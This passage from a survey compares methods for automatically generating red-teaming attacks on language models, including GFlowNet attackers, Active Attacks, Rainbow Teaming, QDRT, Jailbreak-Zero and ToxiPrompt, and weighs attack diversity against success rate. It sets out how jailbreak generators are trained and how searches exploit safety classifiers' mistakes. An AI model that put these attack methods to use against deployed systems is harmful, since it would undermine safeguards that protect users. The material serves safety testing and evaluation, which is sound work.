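| Batch average in place of $Z$, fluency filter | 106 | 91% |
| Batch median in place of $Z$, fluency filter | 110 | 87% |
| Pairwise loss, fluency filter, close pairs ignored | 121 | 92% |

The fluency filter made the largest proportional difference. Removing the learned $Z$ also helped, but the pairwise loss did no better than a simple average, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the pairwise loss is useful because it makes it possible to ignore close pairs. That may be right, but the increase from 110 to 121 clusters is smaller than the full method's standard deviation of 13 across three runs, which averaged 134 clusters.

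*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came to the same conclusion about $Z$ from work on mathematical reasoning. When they replaced an earlier method's learned $Z$ with random noise, average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. The earlier method also produced gradients above a million in 55 of 421 training steps, while GRPO's stayed below seven. They use a batch average instead of a learned $Z$. With it, they reached an ASR@1 of 82.5% and 79.5% on two standard lists of harmful goals, but ASR@1 measures only difficulty.

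The gain in variety also depends on the measure. The full method found more than seven times as many clusters as the GFlowNet baseline, but covered seven categories of harm compared with the baseline's four. Its mean embedding distance was 0.48, above the baseline's 0.33 but well below the 0.79 for Rainbow Teaming, which works from a fixed grid of topics and styles. In a harder test, Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse one method's attacks and then tried the other's. 22.5% of the full method's attacks still worked, compared with only 0.03% of the baseline's.

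### Repairing the target during the search

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that sampling in proportion to reward isn't enough. A generator can only match the rewards of texts it has found, and once some of those work, little in its training pushes it to search elsewhere. The paper proposes repairing the failures already found, so that the generator is no longer rewarded for them.

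In the three-failure example, suppose the tester trains the target until the first failure scores only 0.05. Proportional sampling then gives the three failures 5%, 63% and 32%. If the tester also repairs the second failure, the third gets 75%. Pooling the examples from all three rounds gives shares of 23%, 36% and 41%, which is nearly even. But the pooled examples have a mean reward of 0.54 against the original target, compared with 0.70 for proportional sampling without repair.

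Yun and colleagues built this into Lee and colleagues' method as follows:

1. Train the generator for 1,000 steps, saving every attack that works.
2. Train the target to refuse all the attacks saved so far.
3. Reset the generator to its starting state and empty its store of old prompts, but keep the saved attacks.
4. Repeat until the generator has had 5,000 steps in total, with four repairs along the way.
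5. Train a final generator to imitate the saved attacks from every round.

The repairs added 1 hour 18 minutes, or about 6%, to a 22.5-hour run. The number of queries used for rewards stayed the same.

The paper reports that Active Attacks reached 6 of the judge's 11 hazard categories, while each earlier method reached only one. The evidence is a table with about six example prompts per method, so it could show about six categories at most. One of the six counts only because the judge classified an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus as specialized advice. The corresponding tables for three other targets show four to six categories. The plain GFlowNet's count of one may also be too low, because Kwon and colleagues found four categories with the same target and a newer version of the judge.

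The cross-tests are more convincing. After a target had learned to refuse the plain GFlowNet's attacks, 28% of the attacks from Active Attacks still worked, averaged over four targets. With the roles swapped, 0.2% did. (The paper advertises a ratio of more than 400, from 31.28% and 0.07% on one target. Ratios with such a small denominator are fragile, and on Gemma 3 4B the same calculation gives about 40.)

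As in the example, the added variety reduced difficulty somewhat. Against the original, unrepaired targets, the plain GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 97% of the time and those from Active Attacks 89%. The drop is modest, and most of the attacks found on repaired copies also work on the original model.

### Why repair only delayed narrowing elsewhere

Tava also trained the target on successful attacks, and found that this delayed the narrowing without preventing it. The two designs differ in almost everything else:

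| | Tava | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Each repair | About 12 training steps, on at most 96 pairs of answers | 200 training steps, in batches of 1,024 |
| Number of repairs | 12 | 4 |
| Generator after a repair | Continues | Starts again |
| Objective | Success only, with a weak KL penalty | Proportional to reward |
| Subject of each attack | Assigned goals | The generator chooses |
| What counts as diversity | Distance between the current generator's attacks on one goal | Mainly the spread of attacks over categories, pooled across rounds |

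The size of the repairs probably matters. Counting repeats, each repair in Active Attacks used about two thousand times as many training examples as one of Tava's. By the end of Active Attacks, targets trained on the collected attacks resisted more than 99% of new ones from the same generator. Tava's target did learn from its training pairs, and from the eighth update on it preferred the refusal in all of the last 20. Yet 57% to 65% of the generator's training attacks still worked in the last four iterations, about the same share as against the target that never changed. Because familiar attacks were still rewarded, training did not push the generator away from them.

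Restarting the generator could matter as much, because a fresh copy isn't stuck on one opening. By the later iterations, most of Tava's attacks shared the same opening, and a generator in that state rarely writes anything else that could earn a reward.

The objective seems to matter less than the repairs and restarts. Yun and colleagues also added these to two reinforcement learning methods that do not sample in proportion to reward, one of which uses a novelty bonus, and both then produced attacks that were harder to defend against.

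None of this shows that Active Attacks prevents narrowing in Tava's sense. Each of its five generators could collapse as badly as Tava's did, and the pooled set would still look varied if they collapsed in different places. Tava's generator had to work on assigned goals, so it couldn't have gained variety by moving to a new category of harm. Separating the causes would require running repairs without restarts and restarts without repairs, under both objectives, and measuring diversity within each round and across the pool.

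A tester who copies the stronger repairs should also check that the target hasn't learned to refuse everything, since a search against such a target finds nothing. Tava tested this with 56 harmless requests, and the updated targets refused at most one more of them than before. Yun and colleagues checked general ability on six standard benchmarks and saw little change, but none of the six measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

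## Keeping the best example of each kind

Active Attacks pushed its generator towards new failures by repairing the target's old ones. Quality-diversity search leaves the target unchanged. Instead, the tester divides the possible examples into kinds and keeps the best one found so far of each. A new example only has to beat the best of its own kind, so a very hard sentence about law can't replace an easier one about weather.

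### How MAP-Elites works

The best-known algorithm of this type is MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it in detail and use it to design neural networks and soft robots. Adapted to test examples, it works like this:

1. Choose some features, such as topic and sentence type, and divide each into categories. Every combination of categories is a cell.
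2. Put a few starting examples into the cells they belong to.
3. Pick a stored example at random and alter it.
4. Test the new example, and work out which cell it belongs to.
5. If that cell is empty, or the new example scores higher than the cell's occupant, store it there. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

The stored collection is the *archive*. If $f(x)$ is the difficulty of example $x$ and $b(x)$ is its cell, the search is looking for

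$$x_c^*=\arg\max_{x:\,b(x)=c} f(x)$$

for every cell $c$, whereas a search for difficulty alone wants only the best of these. In the original algorithm the alterations are random, so a new example can land anywhere. Versions for language models often choose the destination first and tell a model to rewrite the example to fit it.

### A three-by-three grid

Suppose a tester wants sentences that a translation system gets wrong, and sorts them by topic (weather, law, sport) and type (statement, question, instruction). A judge scores difficulty from 0 to 100. The tester starts with three easy sentences: "It rained all day" (5), "Whose name is on the lease?" (12) and "Pass the ball" (4). The scores are invented, but the search might continue like this:

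| Step | Sentence picked | Cell aimed at | New sentence | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Whose name is on the lease?" | Law, statement | "The tenant's name is on the lease." | 15 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | "The tenant's name is on the lease." | Sport, statement | "That player's name doesn't ring a bell." | 55 | Fills an empty cell |
| 3 | "That player's name doesn't ring a bell." | Law, statement | "The tenant's name doesn't ring a bell." | 60 | Replaces the sentence that scored 15 |
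| 4 | "The tenant's name doesn't ring a bell." | Weather, instruction | "Tell me if the storm's name rings a bell." | 40 | Fills an empty cell |
| 5 | "It rained all day." | Sport, instruction | "Pass the ball in the rain." | 3 | Discarded, because "Pass the ball" scored 4 |

The archive now looks like this:

| | Statement | Question | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 5 | – | 40 |
| Law | 60 | 12 | – |
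| Sport | 55 | – | 4 |

Six of the nine cells contain a sentence, but only three of those sentences score above 30, and all three rely on the same idiom.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues applied MAP-Elites to safety testing in 2024. Their grid had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. In each iteration, the program picked a stored prompt and a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompt was weak. A language model rewrote the stored prompt twice, first for the new risk and then for the new style. Another language model compared the target's replies to the rewritten prompt and the cell's current prompt, and the program stored the prompt that drew the more harmful reply in the cell.

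After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked against the less guarded Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates aren't comparable with an attacker's success rate per attempt, because each stored prompt is the best of many attempts.

Success rates also depend on the judge. In a separate test, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts for 100 specific harmful behaviours from a published benchmark. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, counted 66 successes, and the benchmark's own classifier counted eight. On prompts about cyberattacks, an automatic judge marked every cell as a success for all four targets, while human experts put the rate between 80% and 94%.

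Replacing the judge's comparisons with Llama Guard's score improved the results as measured by Llama Guard but worsened them as measured by GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. Also, once a prompt reaches the maximum score of 1, no other prompt can replace it, so the archive stops improving. With comparisons, a prompt that draws a more harmful reply can always replace the current one.

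The grid alone didn't keep the prompts varied, because the rewriting model could copy a successful prompt into another cell and change only the words for the topic. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discarded any rewrite that was too similar to its parent, as measured by BLEU. This removed about 24% of rewrites.

| | With the filter | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 99% |
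| Success rate, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 97% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.79 |

The filter lowered the success rate by two to seven points and greatly reduced repeated wording. That seems well worth it, although self-BLEU doesn't measure whether the strategies also differ.

### Whether variety can make examples harder

Samvelyan and colleagues argue that a prompt that works for one kind of crime may work for another after small changes, so each stored prompt is a possible *stepping stone* to a better one in another category. In the translation grid, the law statement rose from 15 to 60 by way of a statement about sport. A search that only edited sentences about leases might never have found the idiom. If this happens often, keeping varied examples raises difficulty instead of lowering it.

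They tested the idea with two reduced versions of the method against Llama 2 7B. One ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other altered prompts only within their own cells. The full method had a higher success rate than both. The second comparison is more useful because the version that started from scratch also could not refine its earlier prompts.

The team then searched for trivia questions that Llama 2 7B would get wrong, with topic, question word and length as the features. Questions generated by reusing stored ones were harder than those written from scratch, with an average score of 0.91 compared with 0.79, and more varied, with a self-BLEU of 0.50 compared with 0.60. This experiment had no version restricted to single cells, so some of the gain may come from refinement alone.

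Work outside language models supports the argument too. In an ablation in *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023), average performance was 1.09 when a new solution could replace only its own parent, and 1.18 when it could take over a different cell. Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", and MAP-Elites found a better best network than a search based on performance alone. When they traced the ancestors of four successful networks, the lineages passed through many parts of the grid. They posted these results as preliminary and said they would redo the experiments. In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020) found that robots with more varied ancestors tended to perform better, though a search that works well for some other reason might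 produce both varied ancestors and better robots.

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) also prove, in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, that the effect can be large. On two families of hard optimization problems, MAP-Elites reaches a good approximate solution in a time that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size. On some of the same problems, a standard evolutionary search that keeps only the best solutions gets stuck and needs exponential time. The proof covers only chosen problems, so a tester can't use it to estimate how often the same happens with prompts.

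Stepping stones matter only when good examples are hard to reach directly. Mouret and Clune point out that if a search could move directly from cell to cell, it could try them all and wouldn't need MAP-Elites. Language models come fairly close to this because they can write an example for any cell on request, though probably not the hardest one that fits.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, compared search methods on a grid of 25 cells, with 45 tests for each maths problem. MAP-Elites found failures in 40% of the cells, random changes and trying every cell in turn each found them in 48%, and a search for the single worst failure found them in 12%. On a grid this small, the archive's search procedure added nothing over brute force, but the search that ignored variety still did badly.

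### Training attackers to fill the cells

Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts and trains nothing. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train the generators themselves to write for particular cells. Their method, QDRT, uses 14 categories of risk and 11 styles of attack, or 154 cells. It splits the styles among four small attackers, all built on GPT-2. Training repeats these steps:

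1. Each attacker receives a cell from its share of the grid and writes an attack for it.
2. The target replies. Llama Guard estimates how likely the reply is to be unsafe and which risk it involves, and another model identifies the style of the attack.
3. The reward is the product of three probabilities: that the reply is unsafe, that it falls under the requested risk, and that the attack has the requested style.
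4. The attack goes into an archive that holds several attacks per cell, and the attackers also learn from stored attacks.
5. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles, giving each attacker the ones it already tends to produce.

The product prevents the shortcut that Beutel and colleagues' attackers found, when they triggered a general classifier and ignored their assigned goals.

Wang and colleagues summarize each archive in two numbers. One is coverage, which here counts every filled cell, even if its attack failed. The other, the *QD-Score*, is the sum of the scores of the best example in each cell, so it can't exceed 154 here. (The translation grid has a coverage of 67% and a QD-Score of 176 out of 900.)

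| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Training for success, with a KL penalty | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| Imitating attacks for a named cell, no reinforcement learning | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
| GFlowNet | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| QDRT | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

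(Each entry is the QD-Score, with coverage in brackets.)

QDRT has the best QD-Score against every target, mainly because it fills more cells, so most of its gain is in variety. Its average score per filled cell is 0.69, 0.62 and 0.86, against 0.70, 0.67 and 0.82 for the GFlowNet. The two lower averages don't necessarily mean that QDRT's attacks are weaker in the cells both methods fill, since the cells that only QDRT filled may be the difficult ones.

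Much of that variety comes from telling the generator which cell to write for. The generator in the third row had only learned to imitate existing attacks for a named cell, and it already covered slightly more of the grid than the GFlowNet, which was not given a cell.

Rainbow Teaming's coverage is surprisingly low given the 92% reported in its own paper. One likely reason is that Samvelyan and colleagues assumed each prompt had the style requested in the rewriting instruction, while Wang and colleagues had a model label the style of the finished prompt. If the rewriter often misses the requested style, the labelled prompts fall into fewer cells. The two studies also used different starting prompts, grids and judges.

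A QD-Score can hide weak examples, since a hundred cells at 0.5 have the same total as fifty at 1. Wang and colleagues therefore plot an *archive profile*, the share of examples that score above a threshold as the threshold rises. Of the nine cells in the translation grid, 67% score above zero, 33% above 30 and 22% above 50. Wang and colleagues report that the share falls most slowly for QDRT against all three targets.

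They also had a newer model, which played no part in training, relabel the styles. QDRT's scores fell to 96.2, 91.9 and 117.4 but remained higher than those of the other trained attackers. This check did not re-evaluate the harmfulness scores, which came from the same classifier that supplied the training reward.

### Keeping more than one example per cell

An archive with one example per cell can't hold more examples than it has cells. It also discards a strong example whenever a stronger one arrives for the same cell, even if the two expose different weaknesses. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead keeps every prompt whose estimated chance of drawing an unsafe reply exceeds 60%. Against one target, it produced an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

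The paper reports about the same diversity for both methods (0.84, measured as one minus self-BLEU). But because self-BLEU takes so long to compute on large sets, Dang and colleagues computed it on only the best prompt in each cell of their archive. This figure therefore doesn't measure how repetitive the other ten thousand prompts are. A tester who stores several examples per cell needs to limit how similar they can be, or each cell may fill up with rewordings of the same prompt.

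### What the cells leave out

The designer's features determine what the search treats as different. In the translation grid, one idiom fills three cells and counts as three kinds of failure. Conversely, two legal statements share a cell even if one fails because of an idiom and the other because of an ambiguous pronoun, so the archive keeps only one. A failure that has nothing to do with topic or sentence type may never come up. Samvelyan and colleagues list their fixed features as a limitation, and Wang and colleagues note that a different list of styles would change both the cells and the scores.

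Even sensible features can suggest the wrong cause for a weakness. Shihab and Afrin tested *process reward models*, which grade each step of a piece of reasoning. They took correct solutions to maths problems and looked for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the overall grade. The axes of their grid were the type and size of the edit. Against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the most effective edits added confident but fake checks of the wrong answer, so the weakness looked like gullibility.

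It was simpler than that. The overall grade was the average over all steps. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average grade of $\bar r$, and someone adds $m$ steps with an average of $\bar u$, the overall grade changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u-\bar r).$$

Adding four steps graded 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the overall grade by 0.15, whatever the new steps contain. The grid helped Shihab and Afrin find this failure, but they needed a control experiment to explain it. Padding with no deceptive content also worked, and edits that only corrupted the reasoning did not. When they used the lowest step grade instead of the average, the number of successful edits fell from 44 to one.

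Because of gaps like these, *T-MAP* (2026), which applies an archive search to language-model agents, measures the variety of attacks separately by the actions they cause, their wording and their meaning. It also describes a rival method that filled a fairly broad range of cells, but mostly with attacks that only partly worked.

### What coverage can certify

A lot can still go wrong after a tester has searched 96% of the cells and fixed the failures found there. Shihab and Afrin distinguish three meanings of "covered". A cell is *visited* if the search has tested anything in it, *exploited* if the search has found a failure there, and *repaired* only if someone has established an upper limit on how bad its remaining failures can be. A search can't establish that limit by itself, because the worst example it finds may not be the worst one in the cell.

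Suppose repair really does hold a share $\rho$ of the cells to a severity of at most $\varepsilon$, no other cell exceeds $U$, and the repair makes none of the others worse. The average severity is then at most

$$\rho\,\varepsilon+(1-\rho)\,U.$$

With $\rho=0.96$, $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $U=1$, that is about 0.06. The worst cell can still be at 1, because it may be among the 4% left over. Shihab and Afrin prove that no share below 100% by itself guarantees any improvement in the worst case.

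They illustrated this on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities. After MAP-Elites explored the grid, they set every cell it had reached to a severity of about 0.02.

| Share of cells covered | Worst severity remaining |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Going from 55% to 82% made no difference to the worst case, and at 99.8% a single cell accounted for all the remaining danger.

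A worst-case guarantee needs a measure of distance between examples as well as a count of cells. If severity can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and every possible example lies within $r$ of a tested one whose severity is at most $\varepsilon$, then no example can have severity above $\varepsilon+Lr$. For text, nobody knows $L$ or $r$. Shihab and Afrin used rough estimates from the Qwen grader and got a bound of $0.02+0.46\times1=0.48$, which is higher than the worst failure they had found in that grader (0.29). The bound didn't improve until they had tested all 25 cells, and even then it left out differences between examples in the same cell.

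Samvelyan and colleagues' results show that a repaired model can resist unseen prompts from earlier searches and still be vulnerable to a new search. They trained Llama 2 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives, then tested it on 300 prompts from three others. The attack success rate fell from 92% before the training to 0.3% after it. But when they ran the whole search again on the repaired model, the search succeeded in 39% of the cells.

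### Grouping examples without a fixed grid

If nobody knows the right features in advance, the search can form groups as it goes. *Speciation* groups similar examples into "species" and uses these groups to choose which examples to alter or combine next. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared two grouping rules and two measures of similarity. The measures were embedding distance and *entailment*, which uses a model to predict whether each text implies the other.

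The *leader* rule lets a prompt join a species if it is close enough to the species' best prompt. The *chain* rule lets it join if it is close to enough other prompts in the species, which can link prompts that have little in common. "The referee blew the whistle" is close to "The accountant blew the whistle", which is close to "The accountant reported the fraud", so the chain rule could put all three in one species.

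Each setup had ten runs of 2,000 tests, with Llama 3.1 8B as both generator and target. The table gives medians over the runs, and the score is a moderation model's rating from 0 to 1.

| Similarity and grouping rule | Species at the end | Average score of the best 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No species | – | 0.60 |
| Embeddings, leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, chain | 55 | 0.80 |
| Entailment, leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
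| Entailment, chain | 2 | 0.80 |

The chain rule looks better than the leader rule, but the runs varied so much that the 95% intervals for its advantage include zero under both measures. The two rules also used different policies on which old prompts to keep, so the grouping may not be the cause of any difference between them. The best prompts became more alike during the search in every setup, and neither rule consistently slowed this.

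The number of species was a poor guide to both difficulty and diversity. A setup that ended with two species did as well on difficulty as one with 55, and setups with more species didn't reliably have more varied top prompts. The two high-scoring setups differed more clearly in their mix of topics. Among prompts scoring above 0.9, the embedding version had 21 species, whose best prompts covered 20 topics. The entailment version had 70 prompts outside any species, which covered only seven topics, and 34 of them traced back to a single starting prompt.

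## Comparing methods with a Pareto front

If one method generates harder examples and another generates more varied ones, ranking them requires deciding how much each goal matters. That decision is unnecessary when one method is at least as good as the other on both goals.

### Dominance

Let $D$ be a method's difficulty and $V$ its diversity. Method $a$ *dominates* method $b$ if

$$D_a\ge D_b \quad\text{and}\quad V_a\ge V_b,$$

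and at least one of the two is strictly greater. The Pareto front is the set of methods that no other method dominates.

Take the eight translation methods that Zouhar and colleagues compared, with embedding distance as the measure of diversity. Seeded MT-breaker, at (27.8, 0.34), dominates the original seeds, all three zero-shot methods and its own variant with visible scores. Seedless MT-breaker, at (48.4, 0.16), dominates the seedless variant with visible scores. Neither of the two dominates the other, so they make up the front. (The two seeded versions have the same diversity to two decimal places, so a third decimal could put both on the front.)

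### Hypervolume

*Hypervolume* turns a front into a single number. With two goals, it is the area of all the points that the front dominates, down to a chosen reference point $(D_0,V_0)$. If the methods on the front are numbered in order of increasing difficulty,

$$\text{HV}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(D_i-D_{i-1})(V_i-V_0).$$

For the translation methods and a reference point of (0, 0), this gives $27.8\times0.34+20.6\times0.16$, or about 12.75.

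Hypervolume is *Pareto-compliant*, which means it always gives a higher score to a set of methods that is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. Only hypervolume and measures based on it were known to have this property until *R2 v2* (2024) introduced a Pareto-compliant version of another measure, R2. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) names the amount of computation hypervolume needs as its main drawback, but that hardly matters with two goals.

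The reference point matters a lot more, and the ranking of the two methods changes between two reasonable choices. Measured from (0, 0), the area is 9.5 for the seeded version alone and 7.7 for the seedless version. Measured from (11.5, 0), so that only difficulty beyond that of the original seeds counts, the area is 5.5 for the seeded version and 5.9 for the seedless version.

*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) places the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst value on the front for each goal. For the translation methods, that would be about (25.7, 0.14), and five of the eight methods would score zero because they fall outside it. A very distant reference point favours the ends of the front, according to *R2 v2*. The rectangles added by the methods at the ends extend to the reference point, so they grow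 as it moves away, while the rectangle added by a method in the middle lies between its neighbours and stays the same size. A hypervolume should therefore come with its reference point and a plot of the methods.

### Different measures give different fronts

The choice of measure also affects which methods reach the front. These are the fronts for the same eight methods:

| Difficulty | Diversity | Methods on the front |
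|---|---|---|
| Average of the two judges | Embedding distance | Seedless, seeded |
| Average of the two judges | Error types | Seedless, seeded, seeded with scores shown |
| Average of the two judges | Different words used | Seedless, seeded, seeded with scores shown |
| A metric that reads only the source text | Embedding distance | Seedless, seeded, seedless with scores shown |

If variety means error types, a tester who wants the most varied set would pick the seeded version with scores shown, although it leads by only 23.90 to 23.80. It also leads in the number of different words, by 2,091 to 2,082, and its texts are slightly longer. These gaps are so small that the third method's place on the front could easily be noise.

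Adding a goal usually makes the front larger, so a front with many goals rules out very few methods. If naturalness counts as well as difficulty and embedding distance, five of the eight methods are on the front, including the original seeds, which are the easiest texts but the most natural.

### Tracing a curve for one method

Most methods have a setting that controls the balance between diversity and difficulty, such as the weight on novelty, the success threshold or the exponent in proportional sampling. A single run shows the result at only one setting. Running a method at several settings and plotting the results gives a curve, and comparing two methods' curves is much more informative than comparing two points at settings the designers happened to choose.

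Some settings can't reach the whole curve. Suppose a generator could end up in any of three states:

| State | Difficulty | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 |

None dominates another, so all three are on the front. Suppose the tester maximizes a weighted sum, $wD+(1-w)V$. B always scores 0.5. A scores $0.2+0.7w$, which is at least 0.55 when $w \ge 0.5$, and C scores $0.9-0.7w$, which is at least 0.55 when $w \le 0.5$. So no weight gives B the highest score. On a plot, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that weighted sums find only the ends of a front that curves inwards like this. Trying more weights doesn't help, as *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) found in structural design problems.

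A threshold can find B. If the tester asks for the hardest state with a diversity of at least 0.4, only B and C qualify, and B is harder. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) explains that varying the threshold traces the full front, including the parts that curve inwards. But no state meets a threshold of 0.95, and ties can produce a dominated answer. For example, if a tester asks for the most diverse translation method with a difficulty of at least 25, the two seeded versions tie, and the tester should then take the harder one.

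These results assume that the search finds the best solution to its problem, but training may not find it. DiveR-CT, for example, enforces its threshold by adjusting a weight, so at any moment it is maximizing a weighted sum. On this front, it could swing between A and C instead of settling at B.

Multiplying the two scores also ranks B first, with a product of 0.25 against 0.18 for each of the others. Beutel and colleagues multiply their rewards too, and they keep each one from getting too close to zero because near-zero rewards hurt training. But multiplication can also rank a method on the front below the others. If B scored 0.4 on both goals, it would still be on the front, but its product would be only 0.16.

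A tester can sometimes fill a gap in the front by pooling examples from two sets. A pool that is half from A and half from C has an average difficulty of 0.55. If diversity is mean cosine distance, the average distance between texts from different sets is at least about the average of the distances within the two sets, so the pool's diversity is also at least about 0.55. The pool therefore beats B on both goals. Similarly, a pool of fifty seedless and fifty seeded translation texts would have a difficulty of about 38.1 and a diversity of at least about 0.25, which would add 0.9 to the hypervolume. Pooling doesn't help a tester who needs every example to be very hard, because half of the texts would still be the easier kind.

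The ends of a traced curve need a separate check, because the point with the highest difficulty score may not contain difficult examples. Lee and colleagues warn that putting too much weight on their harm score would probably lead the generator to produce odd texts that only fool the classifier.

### Moving along the front or moving it

Testers trade diversity against difficulty only when they move along the front. Switching from zero-shot with selection, at (26.6, 0.10), to seeded MT-breaker improves both, because the first method is inside the front. A better generator or a larger budget can also move the front outwards.

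*Jailbreak-Zero*, the January 2026 paper by Hu and colleagues, contains both kinds of move. Their method gives a language model a written safety policy and asks it for thousands of attack prompts in parallel. They measure three goals:

- *Coverage* is the share of policies on which more than 10% of attempts succeed.
- *Diversity* is the number of topics, found by clustering embeddings, among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy.
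- *Fidelity* is resemblance to real users. A small model trained on real user prompts measures how unpredictable a text is, and the score is that figure for the real prompts divided by the figure for the generated ones.

Hu and colleagues claim that when compute is fixed, policy coverage, diversity and fidelity conflict as targets become safer. An attacker can cover more policies by relying on a few strong strategies, which reduces diversity, or by using phrases that no real user would write, which reduces fidelity.

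In the main experiment, Gemma 3 27B wrote 20,000 prompts for each of 14 policies, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. A prompt counted as a success only if all five sampled replies were unsafe.

| Version | Policies covered | Average ASR | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Prompting, steered towards real users | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Prompting, told to avoid an earlier topic | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
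| Fine-tuned on successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Fine-tuned, near-duplicates removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Fine-tuned, with fidelity training | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Fine-tuned, both additions | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Users can set the balance in several ways. When prompting, they can mix the attacker's next-word probabilities with those of a model trained on user prompts:

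$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{user}}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more realistic prompts and fewer successes (the second row uses 0.2). The attacker can also be shown an earlier success and told to choose another topic. For fine-tuning, the adjustable settings are how many successful prompts to start from before removing the most similar ones, and how many pairs of realistic and unrealistic prompts to add. The control without retraining that the paper advertises applies only to the settings used while prompting, because changing the fine-tuning data means training the attacker again.

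How much an attacker's success rate falls when its topics become more varied depends heavily on the method. Telling the prompted attacker to avoid an earlier topic increases the number of topics by 15% and reduces its success rate by almost a quarter. Removing near-duplicates from the fine-tuning data increases the number of topics by 90% and reduces the success rate by only 7%. The extra topics seem well worth that reduction, even though this method leaves one more policy uncovered. Clustering the prompts more finely or more coarsely changed the number of topics, but the attacker trained without near-duplicates always had more.

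The fine-tuned version with both additions beats every prompting-only version on all the measures in the table, so fine-tuning moved the front outwards. Each of the other fine-tuned versions has either fewer topics or lower fidelity than plain prompting. Fine-tuning also needed extra compute and successful prompts to learn from, so this result doesn't contradict the claim that the goals conflict at a fixed budget. The gain in topics may also be partly due to sample size. If an attacker finds fewer than 1,000 successes for a policy, the count covers only those, and a smaller sample usually contains fewer topics.

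The front can also move inwards. After two rounds of training the target to refuse earlier attacks, the prompted attacker's success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7% and its number of topics from 196 to 165. The fine-tuned attacker learned from each new version of the target, and its success rate fell to 39.4% and its number of topics to 306.

### ToxiPrompt

Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, train the generator in two stages to balance varied prompts against toxic replies. The first stage rewards only novelty, in both wording and embeddings. The second mainly rewards toxicity, with a weight of 6 against 0.25 for novelty, while a gradually weakening KL penalty keeps the generator close to the first-stage model. They then choose the checkpoint with the highest harmonic mean of diversity and toxicity. Changing the weights or the penalty could shift the balance, but the harmonic mean selects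 a single point, so the study doesn't trace a trade-off curve.

The generator and the target were both versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Each prompt's toxicity score is the highest that Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier, gave to any of several replies. Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs.

| Method | One minus self-BLEU | Distinct-2 | Toxicity | Harmonic mean | Training time, up to |
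|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 50 hours |
| Gradient-based | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 50 hours |
| GFlowNet | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 72 hours |
| CALM | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 80 hours |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 80 hours |

ToxiPrompt dominates all four older methods on either measure of diversity, so by these figures none of them is on the front. Without ToxiPrompt, the front would depend on the measure. CALM dominates the other three when diversity is measured by self-BLEU, but with Distinct-2 both CALM and the gradient-based method would be on the front. The comparison also depends on which classifier judges toxicity. Perspective scores CALM slightly higher than the GFlowNet, whereas Detoxify scores the GFlowNet much higher (0.61 to 0.42).

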